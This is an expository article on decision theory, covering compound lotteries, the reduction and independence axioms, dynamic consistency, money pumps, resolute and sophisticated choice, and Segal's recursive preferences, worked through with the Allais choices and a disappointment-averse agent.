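# Recursive preferences without reduction of compound lotteries, and dynamically consistent choice beyond expected utility

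## What are compound lotteries, and what does it mean to choose consistently over time?

Decision theory is the study of choice when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard account is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from a few axioms in the 1940s. The most contested axiom is independence. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have described many agents, including human subjects, whose choices violate it. Critics often object that such agents cannot stick to their own plans.

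Recursive preferences are one answer to that objection. An agent with recursive preferences values a multi-step gamble by working backward from the last step, and it may care about the steps themselves as well as the final odds. The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus began this line of work in 1978, and in 1990 Uzi Segal developed the version most directly relevant to independence.

### Lotteries and expected utility

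A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes, resolved in one step. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing is a lottery. A sure payment of 40 is also a lottery, with one possible prize.

A mixture of two lotteries is a lottery whose probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, writes the mixture of p and q as αp + (1 − α)q, where each prize x has probability αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x). For example, mixing a ticket that has a 50% chance of paying 100 with a sure payoff of 0, in equal parts, gives a 25% chance of 100.

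An expected-utility agent assigns a utility u(x) to each outcome x. It multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the lottery with the highest total. If the agent's utility is the square root of the money it receives, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, while 40 for sure has a utility of √40, about 6.3. The agent therefore takes the 40, even though the ticket pays 50 on average.

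The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery. For the square-root agent, the ticket's certainty equivalent is 25, because the ticket's expected utility is 5 and √25 = 5. The concept does not depend on expected utility, and *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020) defines it in the same way for preferences in general.

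Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) states it in symbols: if p ≿ q (p is at least as good as q), then λp + (1 − λ)r ≿ λq + (1 − λ)r for every lottery r and every λ between 0 and 1. The square-root agent obeys it. It prefers 40 to the ticket, and when each is mixed half and half with a payoff of zero, it still prefers a 50% chance of 40 (expected utility about 3.2) to a 25% chance of 100 (expected utility 2.5).

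A mixture is a single list of probabilities and has no steps, but the usual argument for independence, though natural, assumes that it happens in two. According to this argument, the agent ends up with r with probability 1 − λ whatever it chose, so only the other possibility matters, and there it chooses between p and q.

### Compound lotteries and reduction

A compound lottery is a lottery whose prizes are tickets for further lotteries, so it is resolved in stages. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives the ticket from above (heads) or nothing (tails). The first stage is the toss, and the second is the draw on the ticket. In Dillenberger's notation, a two-stage lottery Q assigns probability Q(q) to each one-stage lottery q. The first stage selects a q, and the second draws the prize from it.

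Multiplying the probabilities along each branch turns any compound lottery into a one-stage lottery. Here the chance of 100 is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Reduction is the axiom that a compound lottery is exactly as good as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

The reduction axiom is easy to overlook in expected utility theory, because the theory ranks only probability distributions over final outcomes. But the axiom does restrict preferences. Someone who hates to win the toss and then lose the draw would pay a little to swap the coin and the ticket for a single draw with a 25% chance of 100. This person violates reduction because of that preference, and may know that the odds are the same.

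### Decision trees, plans and consistency

So far the agent has chosen once and then waited. When it can also choose along the way, theorists draw the problem as a decision tree, made up of choice points, where the agent decides, and chance points, where the world does. A small one:

- **Start (choice).** Take 8 and stop, or play.
  - **Play (chance).** A fair coin comes down. Tails pays nothing.
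    - **Heads (choice).** Take 40, or take the ticket.
      - **Ticket (chance).** 100 with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing.

A plan, or strategy, specifies in advance what the agent will do at every choice point it might reach. This tree allows three plans: take the 8; play and take the 40 after heads; or play and take the ticket after heads. If we multiply the probabilities along the branches, the plans amount to 8 for sure, a 50% chance of 40, and a 25% chance of 100. The square-root agent values them at about 2.8, 3.2 and 2.5, so it plans to play and take the 40.

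Folding back reaches an answer from the other end. As Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, describe the technique, the agent first settles the last choices in the tree, then puts the value of the best option in place of each of those choice points, and repeats this on the smaller tree until it reaches the start. For the square-root agent:

1. The ticket has a certainty equivalent of 25, which is less than 40, so after heads the agent would take the 40.
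2. Playing is therefore a 50% chance of 40, with a certainty equivalent of 10.
3. Since 10 is more than 8, the agent plays.

The result is the plan that looked best from the start, as it always is for an expected-utility agent. Folding back works only if the agent can settle each late choice without knowing what it would do at the others. Gul and Lantto illustrate this with a commuter who finds two plans equally good and no other plan better: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. If folding back works for this commuter, then driving in the rain and walking in the sun must be just as good a plan, because each is already a best choice for its weather.

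An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later choice, it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. An agent that plans to take the ticket, sees heads, and takes the 40 instead is dynamically inconsistent, unless it has learned something it did not foresee when planning. Gul and Lantto's formal definition is narrower, requiring that one ranking of lotteries account for the strategies a decision maker follows in every decision tree. This definition assumes reduction, because it identifies each strategy with its final probabilities. An agent can carry out all its plans without meeting it.

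Consequentialism, also called separability, means choosing at each point based only on what can still happen. (In moral philosophy, the word means the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong.) After heads, a consequentialist chooses between 40 and the ticket exactly as it would if there had been no toss. An agent that takes the 40 when there is no toss, but takes the ticket after a toss that could have left it with nothing, is not a consequentialist in this sense.

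The two requirements together imply expected utility under Gul and Lantto's definition of consistency, an observation they credit to Peter Hammond. The charge that agents who violate independence contradict themselves comes from this result. Segal's theorem concerns agents who fold back but give up reduction.

### The common-ratio choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. The version used most often since comes from a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Subjects choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

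- **A:** 3000 for sure.
- **B:** an 80% chance of 4000, otherwise nothing.
- **C:** a 25% chance of 3000, otherwise nothing.
- **D:** a 20% chance of 4000, otherwise nothing.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) report in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that 80% of the subjects chose A over B, and 65% chose D over C. This pattern is called the common ratio effect because C and D are made from A and B by dividing both chances of winning by four.

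No expected-utility agent chooses both A and D. Set the utility of nothing at zero, which is only a choice of scale. Then:

Preferring A to B means u(3000) > 0.8 u(4000). Preferring D to C means 0.2 u(4000) > 0.25 u(3000), and multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 u(4000) > u(3000).

No utility function can satisfy both lines. C gives a 25% chance of playing A and a 75% chance of nothing, and D does the same with B, so under the independence axiom anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

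Researchers disagree about whether these choices reveal a preference or partly reflect noise. People often answer the same question differently when asked twice. For an expected-utility agent, the gap in value between C and D is a quarter of the gap between A and B, so random errors of the same size reverse the choice between C and D more often. If 80% choose A and the errors follow a bell curve, only about 58% will choose C, even though nobody violates independence. To avoid this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, had 900 participants put values on lotteries instead of only choosing between them. They found no systematic common-ratio preference.

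Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations have their own biases, and that the noise just described pulls choices towards an even split but never past it. Their test therefore requires majorities for both A and D. Kahneman and Tversky's results pass, with 80% choosing A and 65% choosing D. Of 143 experimental designs in a recent survey, 41% pass and 7% show the reverse pattern. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own experiments, 10% pass and 10% show the reverse pattern.

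Much of that difference may come from the sums of money offered. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent that distorts probabilities and so violates independence. It made the common-ratio choices in only 383 of the 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds they tested. In all 383, the sure prize was within 20% of the risky option's average payout, as with the sure 3000 and B's average of 3200.

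Expected utility could still fit the data under a more permissive account of noise, which assumes only that people pick the option they really prefer at least half the time. But a test based on that assumption has little power to detect violations. In 10,000 simulated data sets from another probability-distorting agent, it rejected expected utility in 3, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727. On balance, the effect seems real in the region Kahneman and Tversky studied, but much less general than its fame suggests. Nor is it clear which theory should replace expected utility, since *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports regularities across a wider range of lotteries that no prominent alternative explains. The argument about consistency does not depend on these findings, because it concerns what an agent with such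 preferences could coherently do, however many people have them.

### A disappointment-averse agent

Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion describes one simple agent of this kind. An outcome is disappointing if it is worse than the value of the lottery as a whole, and elating if it is better. The agent gives disappointing outcomes extra weight, measured by a coefficient β. When β = 0 the agent maximises expected utility, and when β is positive it is averse to disappointment.

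The value v of a lottery appears on both sides of this definition because it determines which outcomes disappoint and also depends on them. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) puts the condition in an easier form, with v as the only number at which expected elation equals (1 + β) times expected disappointment. Expected elation is the average amount by which outcomes exceed v, counting the others as zero, and expected disappointment is the average shortfall below v, counted the same way.

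Let utility be linear, so that it is just the amount of money, and let β = 1, so that disappointment counts double. Consider a chance p of a prize x and otherwise nothing. Winning beats v by x − v, and losing falls short of it by v. The condition becomes

p(x − v) = 2(1 − p)v,

and solving for v gives

v = px / (2 − p).

Because utility is money here, v is also the certainty equivalent. For the ticket with a 50% chance of 100, v is 50/1.5, or about 33. As a check, expected elation is half of 67 and expected disappointment is half of 33, so the first is twice the second.

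The agent's values for the four Allais lotteries, next to what they pay on average and what the subjects chose, are:

| Lottery | Average payout | Value to the agent | Share of subjects choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3000 for sure | 3000 | 3000 | 80% |
| B: 80% chance of 4000 | 3200 | 2667 | 20% |
| C: 25% chance of 3000 | 750 | 429 | 35% |
| D: 20% chance of 4000 | 800 | 444 | 65% |

The agent picks A over B and D over C, as most of the subjects did. It values a lottery at the average payout times 1/(2 − p). This factor is 1 for a sure thing and 0.83 at a probability of 80%, so the agent values the 80% chance at a sixth less than its average payout and prefers the sure thing. The factor is nearly the same at 25% (0.57) and 20% (0.56), so between those two lotteries the agent chooses the one with the larger prize.

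It treats the smaller numbers from the decision tree the same way. Offered 40 or the ticket outright, it takes the 40, because it values the ticket at only 33. But before the coin toss, it prefers planning to take the ticket. That plan gives an overall 25% chance of 100, which it values at 14.3, while planning to take the 40 gives a 50% chance of 40, which it values at 13.3.

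## Why does breaking independence seem to make an agent inconsistent?

The disappointment-averse agent's conflict over the 40 and the ticket also arises in Allais's choices, the example used in most of the literature on consistency.

### The Allais choice as a tree

One small tree offers both lottery C (a 25% chance of 3000) and lottery D (a 20% chance of 4000):

- **Start (chance).** With probability 0.75 the agent gets nothing.
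  - **With probability 0.25 (choice).** Take 3000, or gamble.
    - **Gamble (chance).** 4000 with probability 0.8, otherwise nothing.

Suppose the agent accepts both reduction and consequentialism.

1. At the start it multiplies out the probabilities, as reduction allows. The plan to take the 3000 is then lottery C, which it values at 429, and the plan to gamble is lottery D, which it values at 444. It plans to gamble.
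2. The 25% chance comes up. The agent now ignores the 75% branch, as consequentialism requires, and compares 3000 for sure with an 80% chance of 4000, which it values at 2667.
3. It takes the 3000.

This is dynamic inconsistency, because the agent has learned nothing it did not foresee. A trader could profit from it. Suppose the agent starts with a right to 3000 if the 25% chance comes up. The trader offers to replace that right with the gamble for a fee of 10, and the agent accepts because the swap is worth about 16 to it. If the chance comes up, the trader offers to exchange the gamble for 3000 for a further fee of 300. The agent accepts again, because it would keep 2700 and it values the gamble at only 2667. It has now paid 310 for the 3000 it would have received without trading. If the chance had not come up, it would have paid 10 for nothing.

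Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, doubts that anyone would lose much this way, since competition between traders would lower the fees and the agent would eventually notice. But even a tiny fee would leave the agent worse off in every case than if it had refused to trade.

In 1968, Howard Raiffa used the same conflict to argue for independence. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells his example. An agent will draw a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball brings a fixed prize, and a white ball brings a choice between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 the agent announces what it would choose after a white ball, at 9:00 it draws, and at 9:05 it chooses if the ball was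 white.

If the choice at 9:05 should not depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and the announcement at 8:55 should match that choice, then the announcement must be the same whatever the orange prize is, as independence requires. But if the orange prize is $1 million in one version and nothing in another, the announcements are the choices in Allais's original problem of 1953, and most people's answers to that problem change with the orange prize.

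### Hammond's consequentialist argument

Peter Hammond made a general theorem of this reasoning in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). It has four premises:

1. The agent may face any finite decision tree.
2. At each choice point it behaves as it would if the rest of the tree from there on were the whole problem.
3. The lotteries it ends up choosing depend only on which lotteries the tree makes available. The shape of the tree makes no difference.
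4. Its preferences are continuous, so tiny changes in probability do not make them jump.

From these, Hammond derived that the agent maximises expected utility. Independence follows from comparing three trees. In the plain tree, the agent chooses between lotteries p and q. In the delayed tree, it reaches that choice with probability λ and otherwise gets r. In the one-shot tree, it chooses at the start between the mixtures λp + (1 − λ)r and λq + (1 − λ)r.

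Suppose the agent takes p in the plain tree. The delayed tree contains the plain tree, so by premise 2 the agent takes p in the delayed tree too. The same final probabilities are available in the delayed tree and the one-shot tree, so by premise 3 the agent takes the mixture with p in the one-shot tree. An agent who prefers p to q therefore also prefers the mixture with p to the mixture with q.

Premise 3, which Hammond called consequentialism, includes both the rule of ignoring closed branches and reduction, which treats a plan carried out in steps as equal to a single lottery with the same odds. Following work by Robin Cubitt, Hammond and Zank (2013), in *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, derive dynamic consistency, separability and the reduction of sequential choice from one consequentialist hypothesis, which they apply to whole trees and to their continuations.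 Hammond (2022) still defends the approach in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, again letting the agent face any finite tree.

Someone who doubts reduction has no reason to accept premise 3 as a whole. The later theorems are more useful here because they keep its parts separate.

### Three premises and independence

Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, proved that for an agent that satisfies consequentialism and reduction, dynamic consistency is equivalent to independence. Volij (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries*, proved that for a dynamically consistent agent that satisfies either consequentialism or reduction, the other is equivalent to independence. Lapied and Toquebeuf (2007) state both results in *Consistent Dynamice Choice and Non-Expected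 Utility Preferences*.

The proof links four comparisons between p and q. Each row of the table joins one comparison to the next:

| If the agent | then it also | by |
|---|---|---|
| prefers p to q outright | takes p over q on reaching that choice in a tree | consequentialism |
| takes p over q on reaching the choice | prefers, at the start, the plan to take p | dynamic consistency |
| prefers the plan to take p | prefers λp + (1 − λ)r to λq + (1 − λ)r | reduction |

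Each row also holds in reverse. The three premises together therefore imply the independence axiom, which says that the agent prefers p to q exactly when it prefers a mixture containing p to the same mixture with q in place of p.

Now suppose that independence holds and so do two of the premises. The two ends of the chain agree and two of the links are sound, so the remaining link cannot reverse the ranking either. (To recover reduction in full, the agent must also rank lotteries the same way at every stage.)

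The disappointment-averse agent prefers 3000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4000, but it prefers a 20% chance of 4000 to a 25% chance of 3000. At least one of the three links between these preferences must therefore fail. The theorems don't determine which one.

Reduction is the premise theorists most easily leave unstated. Lapied and Toquebeuf found that it explains an apparent contradiction between two theorems about choice under uncertainty when probabilities are not given. Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker had shown that a consequentialist and dynamically consistent agent could still depart from expected utility in the last stage, while Paolo Ghirardato had shown that no such agent could depart from it. But Sarin and Wakker fixed the order in which the agent learns things. Ghirardato applied the axioms to every possible order, which makes the agent indifferent to the order, and this indifference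 is a version of reduction.

### Four agents in one tree

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen devised a decision tree that shows how agents differ when they give up different premises. It adds a ticket that the agent can take at the start instead of continuing through the tree. With the Allais numbers, the ticket pays 3001 if the 25% chance comes up and 1 if it does not, which is always 1 more than the plan to take the 3000 would pay. The disappointment-averse agent values the ticket at about 430, the plan to take the 3000 at 429, and the plan to gamble at 444.

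| Agent | Premise it gives up | What it does | Would it pay at the start to be bound to the gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Dynamic consistency | Refuses the ticket in order to gamble, then takes the 3000 | No, because it expects to gamble anyway |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic consistency | Takes the ticket | Yes |
| Resolute | Consequentialism | Refuses the ticket and gambles | No, because it will gamble anyway |
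| Recursive | Reduction | Takes the ticket | No, because it likes that plan least |

The naive agent chooses whatever looks best at each moment without predicting its own later choices. Few theorists defend this approach, which in this tree yields 1 less than the ticket whatever happens.

### Planning around a later choice

A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do, rules out every plan it knows it would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. The economist Robert Strotz proposed this in 1956 for people whose tastes change over time, and Hammond illustrated it in 1976 with a potential addict. This person would most like to try a drug and then stop, and would rather never start than become addicted, but once addicted will not want to stop. A naive person starts and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated person never starts because they foresee that they wouldn't stop.

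In the Allais tree, the sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 3000, so it rules out the gamble and takes the ticket. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra modelled this behaviour as a game between agents, one at each choice point, each responding to what the later agents will do.

The conflict remains because the agent still ranks the gamble first at the start. Without McClennen's ticket, a trader could offer to remove the 3000 option in advance for a fee of 10. The agent would pay, because it values the gamble less the fee at 434 and the 3000 plan at only 429. Yet it could have had the gamble for free by entering the tree and gambling. Etchart-Vincent points out that people do buy this kind of help, as when they pay a slimming club to hold them to a diet.

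Writers disagree about which premise the sophisticated agent gives up. Etchart-Vincent says it gives up dynamic consistency. Lotito says it gives up reduction, and considers it dynamically consistent because it carries out the plan it adopts. Both descriptions fit what the agent does in the tree, but Etchart-Vincent also proposes a test that can separate them. The test compares the whole plan the agent would commit to at the start, with the chance events still in their original order, to what it does when it is free to choose along the way. The sophisticated agent in the table fails because it would commit to the gamble but take the 3000 when free. A recursive agent passes because it prefers the 3000 plan in both cases.

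Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, dropped the reduction axiom, citing evidence that people often violate it. Twelve years later, Etchart-Vincent found that this approach was still little studied, and suggested this was because trees are awkward to work with when one cannot simply multiply out the probabilities.

### Risk already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up consequentialism instead. An agent that violates independence cares how the parts of a lottery combine, and Machina sees no reason why it should stop caring once some of those parts have failed to happen. He holds that the risk the agent has run is still relevant, even though it is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" (quoted by Lotito).

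At the choice point in the Allais tree, such an agent still counts the 75% chance of nothing. It compares a 25% chance of 3000 with a 20% chance of 4000, just as it did at the start, and chooses the gamble on 4000. In Machina's best-known example, a mother with one gift for two children tosses a coin to decide who gets it. When the loser asks her to toss again, she refuses because the loser has already had a chance.

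A drawback of Machina's account is that the agent must know how it got to each choice. If the disappointment-averse agent had a probability t of reaching the choice between 3000 and the gamble, the plan to take the 3000 is worth 3000t/(2 − t), and the plan to gamble is worth 3200t/(2 − 0.8t). The gamble is worth more only when t is below one half. Two agents with the same preferences and options should therefore choose differently if one had a 40% chance of reaching that choice and the other a 60% chance. Any real choice comes after a great many risks, so the account also needs a rule for how far back to count them.

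McClennen's resolute choice leads to the same behaviour for a different reason. Machina's agent still prefers the gamble when it reaches the choice, whereas McClennen's agent may by then prefer the 3000 and gambles because it resolved to. Critics answer that an agent cannot simply decide in advance to act against the preference it will have when the time comes. They cite Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow afternoon. By the afternoon you will already have the money and no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

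The psychiatrist George Ainslie offered a more practical account of resolve, in which people treat each temptation as a test of a private rule and resist because one lapse would make the next more likely. Etchart-Vincent finds this convincing, but reports that in the few experiments available in 2002, people mostly satisfied consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency.

McClennen argued that resolve makes sense when both the earlier and the later self can expect to gain from it. The Allais tree is a poor case for that argument because the earlier self gains from the resolve but the later self loses by its own ranking. If the 25% chance comes up, the resolute agent holds a gamble that it then values at 2667, while a sophisticated agent holds a ticket that pays 3001.

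### Weaker forms of consequentialism

Gul and Lantto looked for a condition that Machina's defence does not undermine. Machina suggested that an agent may choose differently later out of disappointment or elation at what has happened. But suppose that the lottery the agent liked best at the start is still available, and that every option it now has was also available at the start. Gul and Lantto argue that such an agent has no reason to be disappointed, since it can still have its favourite, and no reason to be elated, since it has gained no new options. Their condition, weak consequentialism, requires that taking the favourite then still be part of an optimal plan.

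The condition does not apply to the Allais tree, because the sure 3000 was not available at the start. The best the agent could plan for then was a 25% chance of it, so the agent remains free to gamble.

For agents that are consistent in Gul and Lantto's sense, and so accept reduction, weak consequentialism is equivalent to betweenness, the property that if two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of them is equally good too. The theorem also assumes that preferences are continuous and favour better odds of better prizes. To see part of the reason for the equivalence, suppose p and q are equally good, and the agent likes nothing else on offer better. It can take p at once, or take a chance that brings q in some cases and a choice between p and q in the others. Taking p at once is optimal, and so is taking the chance and ending with q in every case. By weak consequentialism, taking the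 chance and choosing p when the choice arises must also be optimal. That plan is a mixture of p and q, so the mixture cannot be worse than either.

Gul's disappointment-averse agents satisfy betweenness, so by the same theorem they act in each tree as if they maximised expected utility, with a utility function that depends on the whole tree. This function measures outcomes relative to the value of the best plan and counts each unit below that value twice.

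In the Allais tree, the best plan is worth 444, so winning nothing has a utility of −889, winning 3000 has 2556 and winning 4000 has 3556. At the choice point, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3556 − 0.2 × 889, or about 2667. This is more than 2556, so the agent gambles as planned. If someone offers the same choice outright, the best option is worth 3000, and the agent measures utility from that amount. The sure 3000 then has a utility of 0 and the gamble has −400, so the agent takes the 3000.

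This partly answers a practical objection to resolute choice. Etchart-Vincent observes that a resolute agent cannot in general fold back, so it must compare whole strategies, and a large tree may contain an enormous number of them. An agent that satisfies betweenness can fold back once it has the right utility function, but it needs the value of the best plan to find that function.

Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, shows that an agent can have a separate preference ranking at each point of a tree and keep both reduction and dynamic consistency without being forced into expected utility. Each updated ranking must have one straight indifference curve, meaning one level of value at which mixing equally good lotteries makes no difference. Its other indifference curves can take any form. Segal connects the result to reference points, the standards against which people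 judge gains and losses. The value of the best plan plays a similar part in the calculation above.

Hill (2020) challenges the way economists have formalised dynamic consistency itself, and argues that a better formalisation removes the conflict with non-expected-utility preferences altogether.

### A dispute on LessWrong

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers eventually learned to do without. The post accepts Hammond's theorem but points out that it makes independence sufficient for avoiding exploitation, not necessary. An agent can break independence safely if it plans for the whole tree and sticks to the plan. The post therefore recommends resolute choice and urges readers to stop treating expected utility as the model for people or AI systems.

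The logical point is correct, but commenters found problems with several of the supporting arguments. The author had written that sophisticated agents are also safe from money pumps. Elliott Thornley replied that they can pay for something they could have kept for free, as the agent above does when it pays 10 to be bound to the gamble. The author added a correction.

The post's main example of a resolute agent is one that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. A reader objected that such an agent may not break independence. The objection is correct when each bet multiplies the agent's wealth, because maximising growth then means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which is expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. Sticking to a plan doesn't show that an agent breaks independence, since expected-utility agents stick to their plans too.

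Another reader found that the post's defence of the Allais choices actually supports the opposite choices. The author argues that a large safety net justifies taking more risk with the rest of a gamble. In Allais's original problem, the part common to both options pays a million in one pair and nothing in the other. Most people choose the safer option when the common part pays the million, and the riskier one when it pays nothing.

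The same reader thought that giving up consequentialism means forgoing a gain, since the agent passes up an option it would now prefer. Another comment was that a resolute agent settles its strategy at a special moment, which is obvious in toy problems but may not be for an agent in the world.

The post states Hammond's result as "Dynamic consistency + Consequentialism → Independence". This leaves out reduction, so the post treats consequentialism as the only premise that a dynamically consistent agent could drop. One commenter defended independence as the principle that a nested lottery is as good as a flat one with the same odds. That principle is reduction, and an agent can satisfy either reduction or independence while violating the other.

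## What does Segal's theorem show about two-stage lotteries?

The recursive agent in McClennen's tree keeps to its plans by giving up reduction. Segal's 1990 paper explains how this is possible by separating two ideas that the independence axiom combines: that the probabilities in a compound gamble can be multiplied out, and that replacing one branch of a gamble with a better one improves the gamble. An agent can accept either idea alone without becoming an expected-utility maximiser.

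Von Neumann and Morgenstern already suspected that their rule for combining successive chances was the critical axiom. They hoped that relaxing it would allow for "a specific utility or disutility of gambling" (quoted in Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991, *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*), but they expected the mathematics to be difficult.

### The axioms

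Write δ(x) for the lottery that pays x for certain, and D(p) for the compound lottery whose first stage always hands over a ticket for lottery p. In D(p) all the uncertainty waits for the second stage. The sign ∼ means that the agent is indifferent. In this notation, adapted from Dillenberger, the axioms are:

- **Reduction:** Q ∼ D(Σ Q(q)q). The sum is the one-stage lottery that results from multiplying out the probabilities in Q.
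- **Compound independence:** D(p) ≿ D(q) exactly when λD(p) + (1 − λ)Q ≿ λD(q) + (1 − λ)Q, for every compound lottery Q and every λ strictly between 0 and 1. Replacing a ticket by a better ticket improves the whole.
- **Time neutrality:** D(p) ∼ Σ p(x)D(δ(x)). On the left the second stage settles everything. On the right the first stage does, and the ticket it hands over pays a known prize.
- **Independence within a stage:** the ordinary independence axiom, applied only to lotteries that resolve entirely in the first stage, or only to those that resolve entirely in the second.

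The lotteries p and r can be mixed in two ways. In the compound lottery λD(p) + (1 − λ)D(r), a toss decides whether the prize is drawn from p or r. D(λp + (1 − λ)r) gives the same final odds in a single draw. Compound independence applies to the first kind of mixture and ordinary independence to the second. Only reduction makes the two axioms equivalent.

### Why reduction and compound independence force expected utility

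The proof that the two axioms imply ordinary independence takes three steps:

1. Suppose the agent finds p at least as good as q, so that D(p) ≿ D(q).
2. By compound independence, λD(p) + (1 − λ)D(r) ≿ λD(q) + (1 − λ)D(r).
3. By reduction, each side is as good as the single draw with the same odds, so D(λp + (1 − λ)r) ≿ D(λq + (1 − λ)r).

Each step also works for strict preference, so mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion never changes their ranking. If preferences are continuous as well, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the utility function.

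This is the argument from the Allais tree, except that compound independence replaces both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Sarin and Wakker (1994) separate the two in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*. Consequentialism means valuing one branch without looking at the others, and dynamic consistency means using that value unchanged at the earlier chance point.

### Why neither axiom is enough alone

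Any continuous rule V for valuing one-stage lotteries that favours better odds of better prizes can easily be extended to compound lotteries in two ways, however severely it violates independence. The first way is to multiply out the probabilities and apply V to the resulting one-stage lottery. This extension satisfies reduction. The second is to replace each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent and apply V to the lottery over those amounts. This extension satisfies compound independence, and Dekel and colleagues observe that each V has only one extension of this type.

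The two resulting agents have the same preferences over one-stage lotteries. Allais's four lotteries are all one-stage, so no choices among them can count against reduction or compound independence by itself. To test either axiom, an experimenter has to offer compound lotteries. Segal read the evidence from such lotteries as favouring compound independence over reduction.

The table assumes throughout that preferences are continuous and favour better odds.

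| Axioms | Ranking of one-stage lotteries | Ranking of compound lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Any | By final odds |
| Compound independence | Any, and it may differ between stages | By folding back |
| Compound independence, time neutrality | Any, the same in both stages | By folding back with a single rule V |
| Reduction, compound independence | Expected utility | By the expected utility of the final odds |
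| Compound independence, independence within one stage | Expected utility in that stage, any in the other | By folding back |
| Compound independence, independence within both stages | Expected utility in each, perhaps with different utility functions | By folding back |
| Compound independence, independence within both stages, time neutrality | Expected utility | By the expected utility of the final odds |

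Expected utility itself thus comes in different versions when lotteries have two stages, and Segal used the axioms to analyse three. One version, with different utility functions in the two stages, is the form that Kreps and Porteus gave to preferences about early and late resolution. If the agent uses u in the second stage and v in the first, a compound lottery Q is worth

Σ Q(q) v(c(q)),

where c(q) is the sure amount whose utility u(c(q)) equals the expected utility of ticket q. Time neutrality makes u and v the same function, apart from a choice of scale. Then v(c(q)) is just the expected utility of the ticket, and the sum is the expected utility of the final odds. So the agent in the last row satisfies reduction even though nobody assumed it. An agent that keeps time neutrality and compound independence but rejects reduction must break independence in its one-stage choices as well.

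### Certainty equivalents in place of reduction

The agent with compound independence and time neutrality is the one that matters most for the quarrel about consistency. Segal showed that it values a compound lottery P by

V(P) = V(Σ P(p)δ(c(p))),

where c(p) is the certainty equivalent of p. To see why, start with P and swap one of its tickets for that ticket's certainty equivalent. By compound independence the agent does not mind. Swap the other tickets too, one at a time, and the result is a compound lottery whose first stage settles everything. By time neutrality the agent likes this exactly as much as the one-stage lottery over the same amounts, and V already values that.

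The disappointment-averse agent, which values a chance p of a prize x at px/(2 − p), can now fold back the Allais tree:

1. The gamble, an 80% chance of 4000, has a certainty equivalent of 2667.
2. The plan to gamble is therefore a 25% chance of 2667. Its value is 0.25 × 2667/1.75, or 381.
3. The plan to take the 3000 is a 25% chance of 3000, worth 429 as before.

The agent plans to take the 3000 and does so if the chance comes up. Yet it values a single draw with a 20% chance of 4000 at 444, more than the 429 it assigns to a single draw with a 25% chance of 3000. It therefore makes both of Allais's choices without ever abandoning a plan.

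The trader from the money pump cannot exploit this agent. The earlier agent paid 10 at the start to exchange its right to 3000 for the gamble, whereas this one would have to be paid about 48 to agree. Its plan also matches its later choice in the smaller tree with the coin and the ticket. Folding back gives the plan to take the ticket a value of 11.1 and the plan to take the 40 a value of 13.3, so the agent plans to take the 40, which is also what it will choose later.

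This holds for any V that favours better prizes, not only under disappointment aversion, because raising the certainty equivalent of one branch raises the value of the whole lottery. A plan that is best at the start must therefore pick the option with the highest certainty equivalent at every choice it has a chance of reaching, and the agent will still want that option when the choice arrives. Dekel and colleagues describe this as the converse of Machina's approach, which derives later preferences from the initial ranking and the risks already borne. Under compound independence, the initial ranking is derived from the later preferences.

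The agent no longer assigns a single value to a 20% chance of 4000. The chance is worth 444 in one draw and 381 in two. This difference reflects the preference for one-shot resolution that Dillenberger studied.

### The order of the stages

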